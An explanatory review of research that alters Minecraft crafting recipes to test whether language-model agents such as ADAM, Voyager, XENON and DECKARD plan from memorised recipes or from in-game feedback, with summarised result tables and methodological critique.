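# Altered Crafting Recipes as a Test of Whether Language-Model Minecraft Agents Plan from Memory or from the Game

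## How crafting works and what an altered recipe can reveal

In the video game Minecraft, players break blocks, collect what drops and combine it into new items. Advanced items depend on long chains of simpler ones, so since about 2023 researchers have used the game to test how well language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, can plan. The models' training text includes wikis, guides and forum posts that set out those chains in full. An agent that makes a diamond pickaxe may therefore be repeating a chain from its training or working one out from what happens in the game. Researchers try to tell which by changing the recipes and recording what the agent does when the familiar one stops working.

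### From logs to a diamond

A new player starts with no items and gets logs by punching trees. To craft, the player places items in a two-by-two grid, and if they match a recipe, the product appears in a slot beside the grid. One log makes four planks, and four planks make a crafting table, a block with a three-by-three grid that pickaxe recipes require.

Mining means breaking a block to collect it, and harder blocks need better tools. Smelting turns ore into metal in a furnace that burns fuel. *VistaWise* (2025), a paper on a low-cost Minecraft agent, lists the steps from log to diamond. The table below adds quantities to these steps. The quantities for pickaxes come from the Minecraft Wiki, and the one for sticks comes from The Global Gaming's *How To Make Stone Pickaxe In Minecraft*. Those for the furnace and crafting table come from sample plans in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*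 (2023), an early paper on language-model agents.

| Item | Action | Materials it uses up | What the player must also have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 planks | craft | 1 log | nothing |
| 4 sticks | craft | 2 planks | nothing |
| Crafting table | craft | 4 planks | nothing |
| Wooden pickaxe | craft | 3 planks, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Cobblestone | mine | none | wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | craft | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | crafting table |
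| Furnace | craft | 8 cobblestone | crafting table |
| Iron ore | mine | none | stone pickaxe |
| Iron ingot | smelt | 1 iron ore, some fuel | furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | craft | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Diamond | mine | none | iron pickaxe |
| Diamond pickaxe | craft | 3 diamonds, 2 sticks | crafting table |

Researchers call a map of this kind a dependency graph. *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of items joined by arrows, where an arrow (u, q, v) means that a player needs q units of item u to obtain item v. Three arrows lead into the stone pickaxe, from cobblestone (q = 3), sticks (q = 2) and the crafting table (q = 1). The arrows never form a loop, so no item is its own ingredient, even indirectly.

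Following the arrows backwards from a goal gives a list of the materials it requires. A diamond pickaxe takes 3 diamonds, 3 iron ore, 11 cobblestone, 8 sticks, fuel for the furnace, and 11 planks (three logs' worth), including those used to make the sticks. A hand-written list that Lee and colleagues give their agent for mining a single diamond has the same 11 cobblestone and 3 iron ore, but it asks for seven logs, well over what is needed. One wrong recipe can block every step that depends on it. For example, an agent with the wrong recipe for a stone pickaxe cannot mine iron, and without iron it cannot mine diamonds.

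### How the agents work

*MineEvolve* (2026) describes a division of labour that Minecraft agents have increasingly adopted, in which a language model plans and a separate controller carries out each step. The model receives the goal and the current inventory as text and writes steps such as "mine 3 cobblestone". For the controller, Lee and colleagues used either STEVE-1, a trained model that works the keyboard and mouse, or hand-written code that calls Mineflayer, a programming interface to the game. Many agents also have a memory. In *ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024), the memory logs every action with the change in inventory that followed, and passes those records to the component that chooses the next action.

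The planner gets feedback after each step, but the amount varies a great deal. Lee and colleagues tell their agent only whether the step succeeded or failed. The game environment in *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs* (2025) returns the name and quantity of the missing item, and the agent then makes a new plan. In *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, a component reports which step failed and what the agent is carrying, and a language model then adds a reason, for instance that a stone pickaxe "needs 3 cobblestone, but I only have 2".

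That reason deserves some suspicion. *BAR* (2025), a paper on an agent that reasons backwards from its goal, prints an exchange in which the agent has two planks and is told only that crafting a wooden pickaxe failed. The planner answers that it has too few planks and goes to cut another log. This is correct, but the failure report didn't mention a shortage of planks, so the planner must already have had the recipe to explain the failure. If someone had changed that recipe, the same explanation would have been wrong, but the transcript would still have looked like an agent learning from its mistakes.

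### Where a recipe can come from

The planner's recipe for a stone pickaxe can come from parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights. It can also come from supplied text, such as a wiki page, a recipe in the prompt or a dependency graph that the researchers filled in beforehand. Or the agent can learn it from in-game feedback, by trying things and recording what works.

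In the standard game, all of these sources lead to three cobblestone and two sticks, so a high success rate does not show which one the planner used. The prompt in *Ghost in the Minecraft* (2023) includes the line "Don't make plans purely based on your experience", but a planner that ignored this would produce the same correct plan as one that obeyed it. Most agents also mix their sources. Lee and colleagues classify three well-known ones, Jarvis-1, Optimus-1 and Optimus-2, as having the true dependency graph from the start. Their own agent, XENON, starts with a graph that a language model guessed, adds what it learns from carrying out three hand-written plans, and corrects the rest through play.

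Failure in the standard game is just as hard to interpret. A planner with the correct recipe still fails if the controller gets stuck in deep water, which happens often enough that Lee and colleagues built a routine for getting it out.

Changing a recipe takes little work and makes the sources disagree. According to the documentation of Minecraft Forge, a toolkit for modifying the game, a recipe is a short data file that lists a pattern, the items that fill it and the product. Once an experimenter edits that file, parametric knowledge still gives the old recipe, feedback reflects the new one, and supplied text gives whichever version the experimenter chose. A human player could easily find the new recipe, because picking up an ingredient in the standard game unlocks its recipes in an in-game recipe book. An agent that receives only its inventory and a failure message has no such book to consult.

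### A stone pickaxe made of coal

Suppose an experimenter changes the stone pickaxe recipe to require three coal and two sticks. Blackstone and cobbled deepslate would not work as substitutes for cobblestone because, according to the Minecraft Wiki, the standard game already accepts both. Iron ingots would make the recipe circular, since the player needs a stone pickaxe to mine the iron. Coal avoids both problems because the standard recipe does not accept it and a wooden pickaxe can mine it. Lee and colleagues make this type of change in their tests, replacing one required item with another drawn at random from a pool.

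On the first attempt, every planner that knows Minecraft will mine three cobblestone, try to craft the pickaxe and fail. An expert human would do the same, because the standard recipe is the best available guess without any sign that the rules have changed. The test therefore begins with the first failure.

A planner that recites a recipe from memory will keep the recipe on its second attempt and change something else. It may collect more cobblestone, or build a new crafting table in case the old one was faulty. These are sensible things to try if the recipe is correct, so a second attempt with cobblestone is only weak evidence that the planner is reciting. A tenth attempt with the same three cobblestone in the grid is stronger evidence, because by then the agent may be carrying thirty cobblestone and a stack of sticks, which would rule out a shortage.

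Lee and colleagues give examples of a real model getting stuck in this way. They tested prompted self-correction on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, by showing it a failed attempt and asking for a better answer. In one example, the model had proposed making an iron nugget from one iron ore and a crafting table, but a player makes it from an iron ingot. According to the record of the failure, the agent was carrying two iron ore, a crafting table and two iron ingots, the ingredient it needed. The model returned the same recipe. When prompted separately to explain the failure, it responded that the agent had no iron ore or diamond ore, which the inventory in the same prompt contradicted.

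These examples come from the unaltered game, where the model had the recipe wrong from the start. The failed step also used the wrong action, mining instead of crafting, so the failure report did not point to the recipe alone. The examples show what an uncorrected belief looks like in a transcript, but not how often larger or newer models behave this way.

A planner that updates can succeed on its second attempt if the error message lists what is missing, such as three coal. If the message is only "failed", the planner has to search. Suppose it correctly keeps the sticks and the quantities, and has ten other plausible materials to try. Testing them one at a time in random order will take between five and six further attempts on average, and ten at worst. Success by a given attempt is therefore a poor measure of whether a planner updates. A better sign is that it stops repeating recipes that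 have failed under fair conditions.

An agent that learns from the game can still need several failures before it changes a recipe. XENON, the agent of Lee and colleagues, has to work out from failure reports that give no reason whether it has the wrong ingredients or the wrong action. It treats an action as invalid for an item once failures outnumber successes by two, and it revises the ingredients only when mining, crafting and smelting have all become invalid. For a new item with no successes, that means six failures before it drops the cobblestone. Someone who stopped watching after the second attempt would wrongly conclude that XENON plans from memory. The experiment therefore has to run long enough to detect slow updating, and the log has to include each attempt as well as the final result.

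When the agent finally crafts the coal pickaxe, its inventory drops by three coal and two sticks, so it can record the exact recipe. A further check is to start a new world under the same altered rule and see whether the agent goes straight for coal, which would show that it kept what it learned. An agent that goes back to cobblestone may have found the coal by luck, or had no way to store the result.

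Where the agent stores the new recipe also matters, because a result about the agent does not automatically apply to the language model inside it. XENON relies on algorithmic correction, in which fixed rules edit a dependency graph outside the model without querying the model about the recipe. The agent can therefore learn that a stone pickaxe takes coal while the model, if asked directly, would still answer cobblestone.

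The feedback an agent receives must also be accurate. Yu and Lu compared their agent with Voyager, an earlier agent whose error messages name the missing ingredients. They kept those messages after altering the recipes, even though the messages might no longer match the new rules. A planner that followed an outdated message listing cobblestone as missing would look exactly like one planning from memory.

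### Altered, impossible and unfamiliar recipes

An altered recipe, also called a counterfactual recipe, contradicts something the model already knows. It tests whether evidence from the game, or from supplied text, can override that knowledge. Researchers also use this idea outside games, for example by asking models to do arithmetic in an unusual number base.

In an impossible task, the recipes can stay the same, but the agent cannot get the materials. For example, a stone pickaxe still takes cobblestone and sticks, but there is no wood to make the sticks. *Plancraft* (2024), a collection of crafting puzzles with a three-by-three grid and 36 inventory slots, includes tasks like this, and some of its set-ups let the model declare a task impossible. Such tasks test whether the planner can detect that no route to the goal exists. A model that remembers from the standard recipes that sticks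 come from wood is well placed to detect this, so a correct answer reveals little about where the planner's knowledge came from. It may not even reflect an understanding of the puzzle, because *Plancraft* reports that models readily declared solvable tasks impossible.

Unfamiliar recipes involve items or mechanisms the model has never seen, such as a tool that a hobbyist invented last week. The model has no stored recipe for them, but it can still guess by analogy. For example, it could reasonably guess that any new pickaxe needs two sticks. These tasks test whether a planner can discover a rule from scratch. If it fails, the more likely cause is poor experimenting, because it had no old recipe to mislead it.

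A changed recipe counts as altered only for a model that had learned the original. If a stone pickaxe requires coal instead of cobblestone, the recipe is merely unfamiliar to a model that never learned the cobblestone version, and that model's failure to find it can't be attributed to reliance on memory.

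## What models can recall of the standard recipes

Several groups have tested which standard recipes language models know by asking them directly, without letting them play. Large commercial models did well, but small open ones, including the model inside the XENON agent, got most recipes wrong.

### Asking for ingredients

Yu and Lu, who built the ADAM agent, turned the recipes of Minecraft version 1.19 into MC-QA, a set of 754 questions and answers. Each question asks what materials a player needs to craft a particular item. The model has to list the materials in curly brackets, in any order, such as {diamond, stick} for a diamond sword. Three solved examples before each question show the format. Where the game has several recipes for the same item, Yu and Lu took all of them into account.

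The answers leave out quantities and the arrangement in the grid, so a model could get full marks without knowing that a stone pickaxe takes three cobblestone. Some correct answers may not come from memory. In the sample that Yu and Lu print, the last solved example lists a birch boat and a chest as the materials for a birch chest boat, and the next question is about an acacia chest boat. A model that had never read about chest boats could answer it by replacing birch with acacia.

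OpenAI's GPT models recalled far more of the recipes than the open models did. Yu and Lu then trained open models further on MC-QA, which raised their scores. The training was meant to give them the recipes, so it matters little here whether they learned something general about crafting or just memorised the answers. This produced models with good recall and weak reasoning to compare with GPT-4 in a game with altered recipes.

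Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with a broader quiz in *JARVIS-VLA*. Nine of its 47 questions are about crafting (for instance, a jukebox takes eight planks and a diamond), and the rest are about creatures, plants, potions and other topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the answers against a reference list. GPT-4o itself scored 96.6%, and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, scored 75.9%. Among the open models, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters scored 20.7% and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 17.3%.

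These figures are a rough guide at best. Li and colleagues give no separate score for crafting, and GPT-4o graded its own answers. The percentages also don't fit a 47-question test if each answer is marked right or wrong, since 45 correct answers would give 95.7% and 46 would give 97.9%. Nearly all the percentages fit a test of 58 questions, so they may come from a longer version of the quiz.

Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose to 65.5% after further training on text about Minecraft. GPT-3.5 had written much of that text as questions and answers based on web pages, and it made mistakes. In one sample, it wrote that players make petrified oak slabs from logs submerged in water, which is not possible in the game. A model trained on such text can therefore learn recipes that were never in Minecraft.

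### DECKARD: guess the graph, then check it in play

To plan, an agent needs to know the ingredients, quantities, tools and workstations for every item on the way to its goal. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, had a language model guess all of this in advance and then corrected the guesses through play. Their agent, DECKARD, introduced the approach that XENON later adopted.

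Nottingham and colleagues used Codex, a model OpenAI had trained to write computer code, so they wrote their request as code. They asked Codex to fill in a data table with one entry for each of 391 items. Each entry records whether the item requires a crafting table or a furnace, which tool a player needs to collect it, and its ingredients with quantities. The prompt contained two finished entries, for the diamond and the diamond pickaxe. A program then turned the entries into a dependency graph and removed four loops, including one in which planks and the crafting table each required the other.

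Codex named the right ingredients for 66% of the items, and the right ingredients in the right quantities for 55%. On the 37 items that lead from logs to diamond tools, those figures rose to 81% and 69%. The prompt helped a little there, because it included entries for two of the 37, the diamond and the diamond pickaxe, and the pickaxe entry is a good template for every other pickaxe.

DECKARD then alternates between two phases. In the "Dream" phase it chooses what to try next by looking for items it has already obtained that, according to the graph, lead to items it has not. If it has a goal, it keeps only those on the predicted route. For example, if the goal is a wooden pickaxe and the agent has just learned to make planks, it will go on to sticks and ignore doors, although planks make both. In the "Wake" phase the agent carries out the steps to the chosen item, then explores until it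 gets the new item or runs out of time. When it succeeds, it adds what it observed to the graph and marks the item as verified. If it has tried every candidate a set number of times without success, it starts exploring from any item it has obtained, whatever the graph predicts.

DECKARD did not use Codex once play began, so any correction changed the graph and not the model, as in XENON. For example, Codex had listed glass as something a player can simply pick up, but glass comes from smelting sand. DECKARD eventually crafted some and recorded the correct recipe. Because this happened in the standard game, the agent was correcting its model's error rather than overriding a recipe the model had recalled accurately.

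Even with imperfect guesses, DECKARD learned to craft a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps, compared with 32 million for a version that started with no guesses. Much of the difference arose because the controller had to learn by trial and reward how to collect each new material, and without a predicted route it practised collecting about fifteen materials on the way to the pickaxe.

Nottingham and colleagues also tested how wrong the guesses could be before they stopped helping. They took the correct graph, added or deleted arrows at various rates, and measured how long DECKARD took to learn to make a stone pickaxe with it. DECKARD beat the version without guesses even when the errors were large.

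This test is close to the reverse of an altered recipe, since it changes what the agent believes rather than the game, but in both cases the graph and the game disagree. The errors were milder than those a typical altered recipe creates. Every added arrow was for sand, and an agent that brings unnecessary sand to the crafting table wastes time but can still make the pickaxe. Replacing cobblestone with coal in the recipe is like deleting one arrow and adding another, because the agent brings cobblestone it can't use and lacks the coal it needs.

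DECKARD also has no direct way to correct a guess that keeps failing. Lee and colleagues point out that it changes an item's requirements only after it has obtained the item. They designed XENON to revise such guesses earlier, and they use DECKARD as a baseline in their tests of altered rules.

### The guesses of a small model

Lee and colleagues built XENON's first graph in much the same way as DECKARD's, but with Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead of Codex. They began with 67 goal items, mostly tools, armour and simple machines, and asked the model what each one requires. Whenever it named an ingredient not yet on the list, they asked about that ingredient too, which brought the list to 75 items. They then compared the answers with the real recipes. The table shows the results alongside those for Codex.

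| | Codex, 391 items | Codex, 37 tool items | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 75 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredients, ignoring quantities | 66% | 81% | 23% |
| Right ingredients and quantities | 55% | 69% | 8% |
| Items with an unnecessary requirement | 42% | 8% | 57% |
| Items with a missing requirement | 35% | 26% | 57% |
| Average size of error in a quantity | 2.77 | 1.50 | 2.05 |

Eight per cent of 75 is six items. If all the percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B refer to the same 75 items, more than a third of its answers both included something unnecessary and left out something essential. A further 8% of the items don't exist in Minecraft. The model invented them as ingredients for other items, and 23% of the items depended on one of these, directly or through a chain of recipes, so an agent that relied on the graph could never make them.

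Codex and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were tested slightly differently. Nottingham and colleagues scored the need for a crafting table separately from the ingredients, whereas Lee and colleagues counted the table as one of an item's requirements, so forgetting it may have lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score. But the items Qwen2.5-VL-7B was tested on were not unusually obscure, since its 67 goals include 30 of the 37 tool items on which Codex did best.

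Even with its three hand-written plans, XENON started with enough correct information to obtain only 16 of the 67 goals. The model's answers were completely wrong for all six goals in the group based on redstone, a mineral that powers machines in the game.

### Ignorance and loyalty look alike

Suppose an experimenter picks twenty recipes from Lee and colleagues' list and changes one ingredient in each. At the 23% rate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have recalled the original ingredients correctly for about five of them. For the other fifteen, the experimenter has replaced one recipe the model couldn't recall with another. If the agent then fails to make most of the twenty items, the failures may be due as much to gaps in its recall as to planning from the standard recipes.

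A model that wrongly recalls the stone pickaxe recipe as planks and sticks will fail when the altered recipe calls for coal, but it would also have failed with the standard recipe, which calls for cobblestone. Someone who ran only the altered version might conclude that the model was relying on what it had learned about Minecraft in training. It may instead be repeating its own mistake, like the model that kept repeating its wrong recipe for an iron nugget.

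Running the agent in the standard game first helps separate these cases, because failures there can't be due to the altered recipes. A stricter method would be to ask the model for each recipe beforehand and alter only the ones it gets right. This would leave very few recipes to alter for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while for a model that knows nearly all of them, the two methods would give almost the same result.

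A model that can recall a recipe correctly may still fail to use it when planning. In one *Plancraft* puzzle, a model correctly identified the recipe for light grey glazed terracotta but then declared the task impossible, although it had what it needed. Failures like this could contribute to a fall in performance after a rule change, so the standard game remains a useful comparison even for models with excellent recall.

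A correct answer can also come from common sense. *MineExplorer* (2026), a benchmark for exploration in Minecraft, sorts tasks by whether someone who had never played could work out how to do them. That person could work out how to smelt iron, since people heat ore to get metal in the real world, but not a recipe that combines wood, cobblestone, iron and redstone, because nothing outside the game suggests that combination. The stone pickaxe is closer to smelting iron, because its main ingredient is clear from its name and most people would guess that it has a wooden handle. An agent that keeps trying cobblestone may therefore be guessing from the name rather than recalling a recipe it has read. Altering a recipe that is hard to guess would be a better test of memory.

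### Models of 2025 and 2026

The audit of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025, appears to be the only published work that separately measures how many standard recipes a model from 2025 or 2026 can recall. Today's leading models probably know the common recipes, judging by GPT-4o's score on the general quiz, but GPT-4o is an older model and the quiz included only nine crafting questions.

Newer benchmarks tend not to measure recipe recall on its own. *EviCraft* (2026) grades items by how much getting them depends on knowing where materials are, rather than how to combine them. A player can find some items by looking around, while terrain hides others. *BiPACE* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, uses a text-only crafting game called TextCraft. The game's prompt lists the recipes and tells the model not to invent others, so a high score requires careful reading and planning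 but no memory of Minecraft. *DeclineCraft* (2026) comes closer, with questions about the game as of 31 March 2025, but it measures what a model remembers together with what it retrieves from documents, and its questions are not limited to recipes.

Results from actual play are not a reliable measure of which recipes a model can recall. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play a range of video games, had models write code to control a Minecraft character. Three commercial models, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each made the same six items, including a diamond pickaxe. They may have known the recipes from the start, but they could also have reached a correct plan by revising their code after failed attempts, which the benchmark allows. All six open models scored zero. Five of them never produced code that would run, so their scores are not evidence that they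 didn't know how to make a crafting table.

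## Altered recipes in the running game

Yu and Lu quizzed models about recipes and also altered the recipes in the full commercial version of Minecraft. They reported the results in October 2024 and presented the work with the same figures at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025. Lee and colleagues later used Yu and Lu's agent, ADAM, as a baseline in their own altered-recipe tests.

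In the altered game, ADAM still got a diamond in two of three trials. Voyager, the earlier agent with the detailed error messages, made no iron tools, though it had made them in every trial of the standard game. Both agents used the same language model, GPT-4-turbo, so they had the same recipes in memory. They differed in how they gathered evidence and in what their designers had built into them.

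### How ADAM learns a recipe

Yu and Lu gave ADAM 41 ready-made actions, each a short program that collects, crafts or smelts something, so ADAM doesn't choose what goes into the crafting grid. One action gathers logs, for example, and another crafts a stone pickaxe. Each action is labeled only with a letter, so ADAM can't tell from the name what it does. ADAM starts with only the log-gathering action and unlocks others by obtaining new items.

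To learn what an action does, ADAM starts a fresh copy of the game with every item it has seen so far already in its inventory. It runs the action and records what it lost and gained. It repeats this several times, because an action can fail or pick up stray items. Yu and Lu write each record as (S, X, Y), where S is the set of starting items, X the items used up and Y the items gained. The first time ADAM gathers wood, S and X are empty and Y contains logs.

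The language model reads these records and names the items that the action requires and the items it produces. ADAM tests this answer in the game, starting with only the items the model named as requirements. If the product never appears, the model has missed something and must guess again. If the product does appear, ADAM reruns the action without each of the named items in turn. It keeps an item on the list of requirements only if the product never appears in any attempt without that item.

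Yu and Lu illustrate this with planks. In the records, logs disappear and planks appear, and the model lists a log and a crafting table as likely requirements. ADAM takes away the log and gets no planks, so it keeps the log on the list. It then puts the log back, takes away the crafting table and still gets planks, so it drops the table, leaving the correct rule that planks require only logs.

The model's mistake probably came from its prompt, which includes a solved example about redstone torches. The example concludes that crafting requires a crafting table in addition to the raw materials, and the model's answer about planks repeats this reasoning almost word for word. The reasoning is wrong for both planks and redstone torches, whose two ingredients fit in the two-by-two grid. The error does no harm here because the removal test catches unnecessary items. It would be unlikely in an actual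 run because a crafting table is made from planks, so ADAM would not have seen a table before its first planks.

Interchangeable ingredients are harder to test. If either of two fuels will heat a furnace, removing one while the other is still available makes each look unnecessary. The ADAM code that the account YuShu posted on Hugging Face avoids this problem by leaving an item out of later tests once it turns out to be unnecessary, so removing the second fuel leaves the furnace with none.

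ADAM combines the results for each action into a dependency graph. When the graph includes the goal item, ADAM starts a new game with an empty inventory and uses the graph to plan. The graph shows which items each product requires but not how many, so it could capture a change from cobblestone to coal but not a change in quantity from three cobblestone to five.

Yu and Lu measured the graph's accuracy with a standard score, the number of arrows someone would have to add, delete or reverse to correct it. A blank graph scored 32 and ADAM's averaged 2. Reflexion and AutoGPT, two general-purpose agent methods, each averaged 4 when Yu and Lu gave them two of ADAM's techniques: studying one action at a time, and ruling out causes that come after their effects. Yu and Lu give no separate score for the altered game, so the evidence there is how far each agent progressed.

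### Results in the altered game

Yu and Lu show the altered recipes in a diagram, with red arrows for dependencies they removed and blue arrows for ones they added. They don't name the recipes in the text or explain how they chose them. They also don't compare the lengths of the old and new routes to a diamond there, so an agent may have taken more steps in the altered game only because the new route was longer.

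Some of the model's knowledge is wrong in the altered game, which is a more accurate description than theirs, that no prior knowledge is available. The prompt still tells the model that the game is Minecraft and that smelting needs a furnace. Items also keep their usual names, but actions don't.

Each agent had three trials of up to 200 steps in each game. The table shows the average number of steps to each milestone, with the number of successful trials in brackets. The figures before each arrow are for the standard game, and those after it are for the altered one.

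| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAM | 23 (3/3) → 28 (3/3) | 33 (3/3) → 52 (3/3) | 53 (3/3) → 94 (3/3) | 68 (3/3) → 109 (2/3) |
| ADAM, running several games at once | 12 (3/3) → 15 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) → 31 (3/3) | 29 (3/3) → 54 (3/3) | 34 (3/3) → 61 (2/3) |
| Voyager | 8 (3/3) → 95 (2/3) | 10 (3/3) → 152 (2/3) | 27 (3/3) → none | 113 (2/3) → none |
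| Voyager, with diamonds as a set goal | 7 (3/3) → 108 (2/3) | 11 (3/3) → 176 (1/3) | 24 (3/3) → none | 75 (2/3) → none |
| ReAct | 51 (2/3) → 91 (2/3) | 96 (1/3) → 139 (1/3) | none → none | none → none |
| Reflexion | 60 (3/3) → 76 (2/3) | 122 (2/3) → 120 (2/3) | none → none | none → none |
| AutoGPT | 49 (2/3) → 82 (2/3) | 103 (2/3) → 124 (1/3) | none → none | none → none |

The averages seem to cover only successful trials, which makes the agents look faster than they were. Counting Voyager's failed attempt at a wooden tool in the altered game as 200 steps would raise its average from 95 to 130. On the same basis, ADAM's average for a diamond would rise from 109 to 139.

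Steps are also counted differently for different agents. For ADAM, a step is one run of a ready-made action, which may mine 16 blocks of stone. For Voyager, it is one round of writing and running a program. It is therefore safer to compare each agent's results with its own in the standard game than with another agent's.

ADAM took 41 more steps to reach a diamond in the altered game than in the standard one. It was already 41 steps behind when it made its first iron tool, so the delay came from the earlier stages. The new recipes may have made the route longer, or the model may have made more wrong guesses for ADAM to test. Successes fell from three to two, a difference of one trial that could easily be due to chance.

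ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT are general methods for running language-model agents. ReAct has the model reason in writing before each action, Reflexion adds a review of past failures, and AutoGPT splits a goal into smaller tasks. None of them made an iron tool in either game, so their failure in the altered game doesn't show how altered recipes affect them.

Their failure in the standard game may not be typical of the methods. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) adapted the same three methods to Minecraft differently. Their AutoGPT made iron tools in all three trials, while ReAct and Reflexion didn't make even a wooden tool. The results of weak agents like these depend heavily on how researchers connect them to the game.

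### Voyager and its outdated messages

Voyager plays by writing programs. GPT-4 proposes a task and writes code to carry it out, then revises the code if it fails. Voyager saves the programs that work in a library for later use. Wang and colleagues intended the agent to draw on what GPT-4 had learned in training, and they say its choice of tasks uses the model's "internet-scale knowledge".

Voyager was also tested on tasks its paper calls "unseen", such as making a golden sword or a compass in a new world with an empty inventory. The tasks were new to the agent, but the recipes were standard, and GPT-4 could have read them during training. Success therefore could not show whether Voyager would cope with a changed recipe.

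Yu and Lu's altered game did test this, and Voyager did badly. It took an average of 95 steps to make a wooden tool, compared with 8 in the standard game. It then needed another 57 steps to make a stone tool, compared with about two in the standard game. It never made an iron tool in the altered game, and neither did the version that Yu and Lu had set to look for diamonds.

Three trials are very few, but a difference this large is still unlikely to be due to chance. If the recipes made no difference and three of Voyager's six runs were going to produce an iron tool anyway, all three would fall in the standard game only one time in twenty. Together, the two versions of Voyager succeeded in all six runs of the standard game and none of the six runs of the altered one, which would happen by chance about one time in 900.

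The results suggest that Voyager depended on the old recipes, but they don't indicate whether it got them from GPT-4's memory or from its error messages, which Yu and Lu left unchanged in the altered game. These messages can give the exact materials missing, such as seven more iron ingots for an iron chestplate.

A message that still gives the old recipe could mislead even a planner with no memory of Minecraft. In the standard game the messages give the correct recipe, so Voyager's eight steps to a wooden tool could reflect good recall, good feedback or both.

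Voyager's system for checking its own work could also reintroduce the standard recipe. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether each task succeeded and, if not, suggests how to complete it. If it suggests the standard recipe, the first copy may be more likely to keep trying that recipe.

Voyager may also give up too early, because it switches to a different task after four unsuccessful rounds of writing code. Testing replacements one at a time for the cobblestone in a stone pickaxe could easily take more rounds than that. Voyager's design does not favour a long search, although it might return to the pickaxe later or write a program that tries several materials at once.

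Correcting the messages and running Voyager again in the altered game would help separate these explanations. If Voyager then made iron tools as quickly as before, the outdated messages would be the likely cause of its failure. Another run with messages that report only "failed" would show whether it could find the new recipes without being told. Yu and Lu report neither run.

Voyager made stone tools in two of its three altered trials. It may have learned a new recipe despite the misleading messages, or made a tool whose recipe had not changed. The published results don't show which happened.

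### Why ADAM hardly needs to search

ADAM's way of learning gives it a large advantage in an altered game. Suppose a stone pickaxe now takes coal instead of cobblestone, and ADAM has already seen coal, cobblestone, sticks and a crafting table. It starts the test with all of them in its inventory. The action for making a stone pickaxe specifies only the product, so the game uses whichever materials the current recipe requires. The coal and sticks disappear from the inventory, a pickaxe appears, and ADAM has a record of the new ingredients.

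It has found the recipe without trying cobblestone. An agent that starts with nothing, like Voyager, has to think of trying coal and mine some before it can discover that coal works. ADAM also starts its final run with an empty inventory, but by then it has learned the recipes.

ADAM also gets its clearest evidence from crafting. Mining often collects unwanted blocks or fails to find the right ore, whereas crafting uses up its ingredients and produces the item. The model mainly has to identify items that are needed but not used up, such as the crafting table, and the removal test can correct its list if it includes too many.

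Yu and Lu connected ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT to ADAM's system for running and recording actions, which allows a rough check on how much this matters. The three methods took between 16 and 40 more steps to make a wooden tool in the altered game than in the standard one, while Voyager took 87 more. The difference fits the idea that ADAM's method of gathering evidence protects an agent from outdated recipes. But the methods differ in many other ways and there were few trials, so this is only weak evidence.

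The code YuShu posted shows two more ways ADAM's results depend on what its designers supplied. When ADAM samples an action, the program repeats it until the agent gains something, and shows the model only the successful attempts. If the action required an item ADAM had never seen, the loop could go on forever. In the standard game, a table written in advance prevents this by unlocking certain actions as the agent obtains each item.

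After a recipe change, that table could leave the agent stuck. If it made the stone pickaxe action available as soon as ADAM had cobblestone, the agent might start sampling before it had ever seen coal. Changing the table to require coal as well would avoid this, but it would also give the agent a clue about the new recipe. Yu and Lu do not explain how they handled the table in the altered game, and their experiments may have used different settings from the posted code.

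Some of the rules ADAM learns come from its ready-made actions, not from Minecraft. In the posted code, the action for making a crafting table throws away four planks and then uses a cheat command to give the agent a table, so editing the game's recipe would not affect it. Similarly, the action for mining coal stops immediately if the agent has no wooden pickaxe. Changing these rules for ADAM would require editing its actions as well as the game.

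ADAM's success therefore shows that an agent can learn altered recipes from play even when its language model has memorized different ones. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4-turbo would abandon a memorized recipe, because ADAM never prompts the model to propose a recipe before showing it what happened in the game.

The final run tests to some extent whether the model relies on memory, because GPT-4-turbo has to plan with a graph that contradicts the standard recipes while seeing the familiar name of every item. It could have ignored the graph and planned from memory, but ADAM reached a diamond in two of three trials. The model was evidently able to follow altered recipes once it had them in writing.

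### Teaching a model more standard recipes

Yu and Lu also tested how much ADAM's learning step depends on the model's memory. They replaced GPT-4-turbo with other models and had each one infer requirements from records of what an action used up and produced. Two of the models had further training on MC-QA, Yu and Lu's set of questions about standard recipes.

The table shows the number of successes out of 35 in each game after the removal test, and the average number of unnecessary or wrong items in the model's guesses before the test.

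| Model | Successes, standard game | Successes, altered game | Wrong items per guess, standard | Wrong items per guess, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 35 | 35 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 35 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34 | 32 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 23 | 16 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Llama-2-70B, trained on recipes | 27 | 15 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on recipes | 5 | 0 | 1.8 | not available |

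The GPT-4 models succeeded every time in both games. Although they had learned the standard recipes well, they used the ingredients in the records when the two differed. This is more direct evidence about the models than the diamonds ADAM obtained. The task was fairly easy, though, because the records already listed the ingredients, and the result doesn't show what the same models would do after a failed attempt with no explanation.

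Training Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, on the standard recipes raised its score in the standard game from 23 to 27. In the altered game, the trained version scored 15 and the original 16. Yu and Lu take the results as a whole to mean that ADAM relies mainly on a model's reasoning ability and much less on its prior knowledge.

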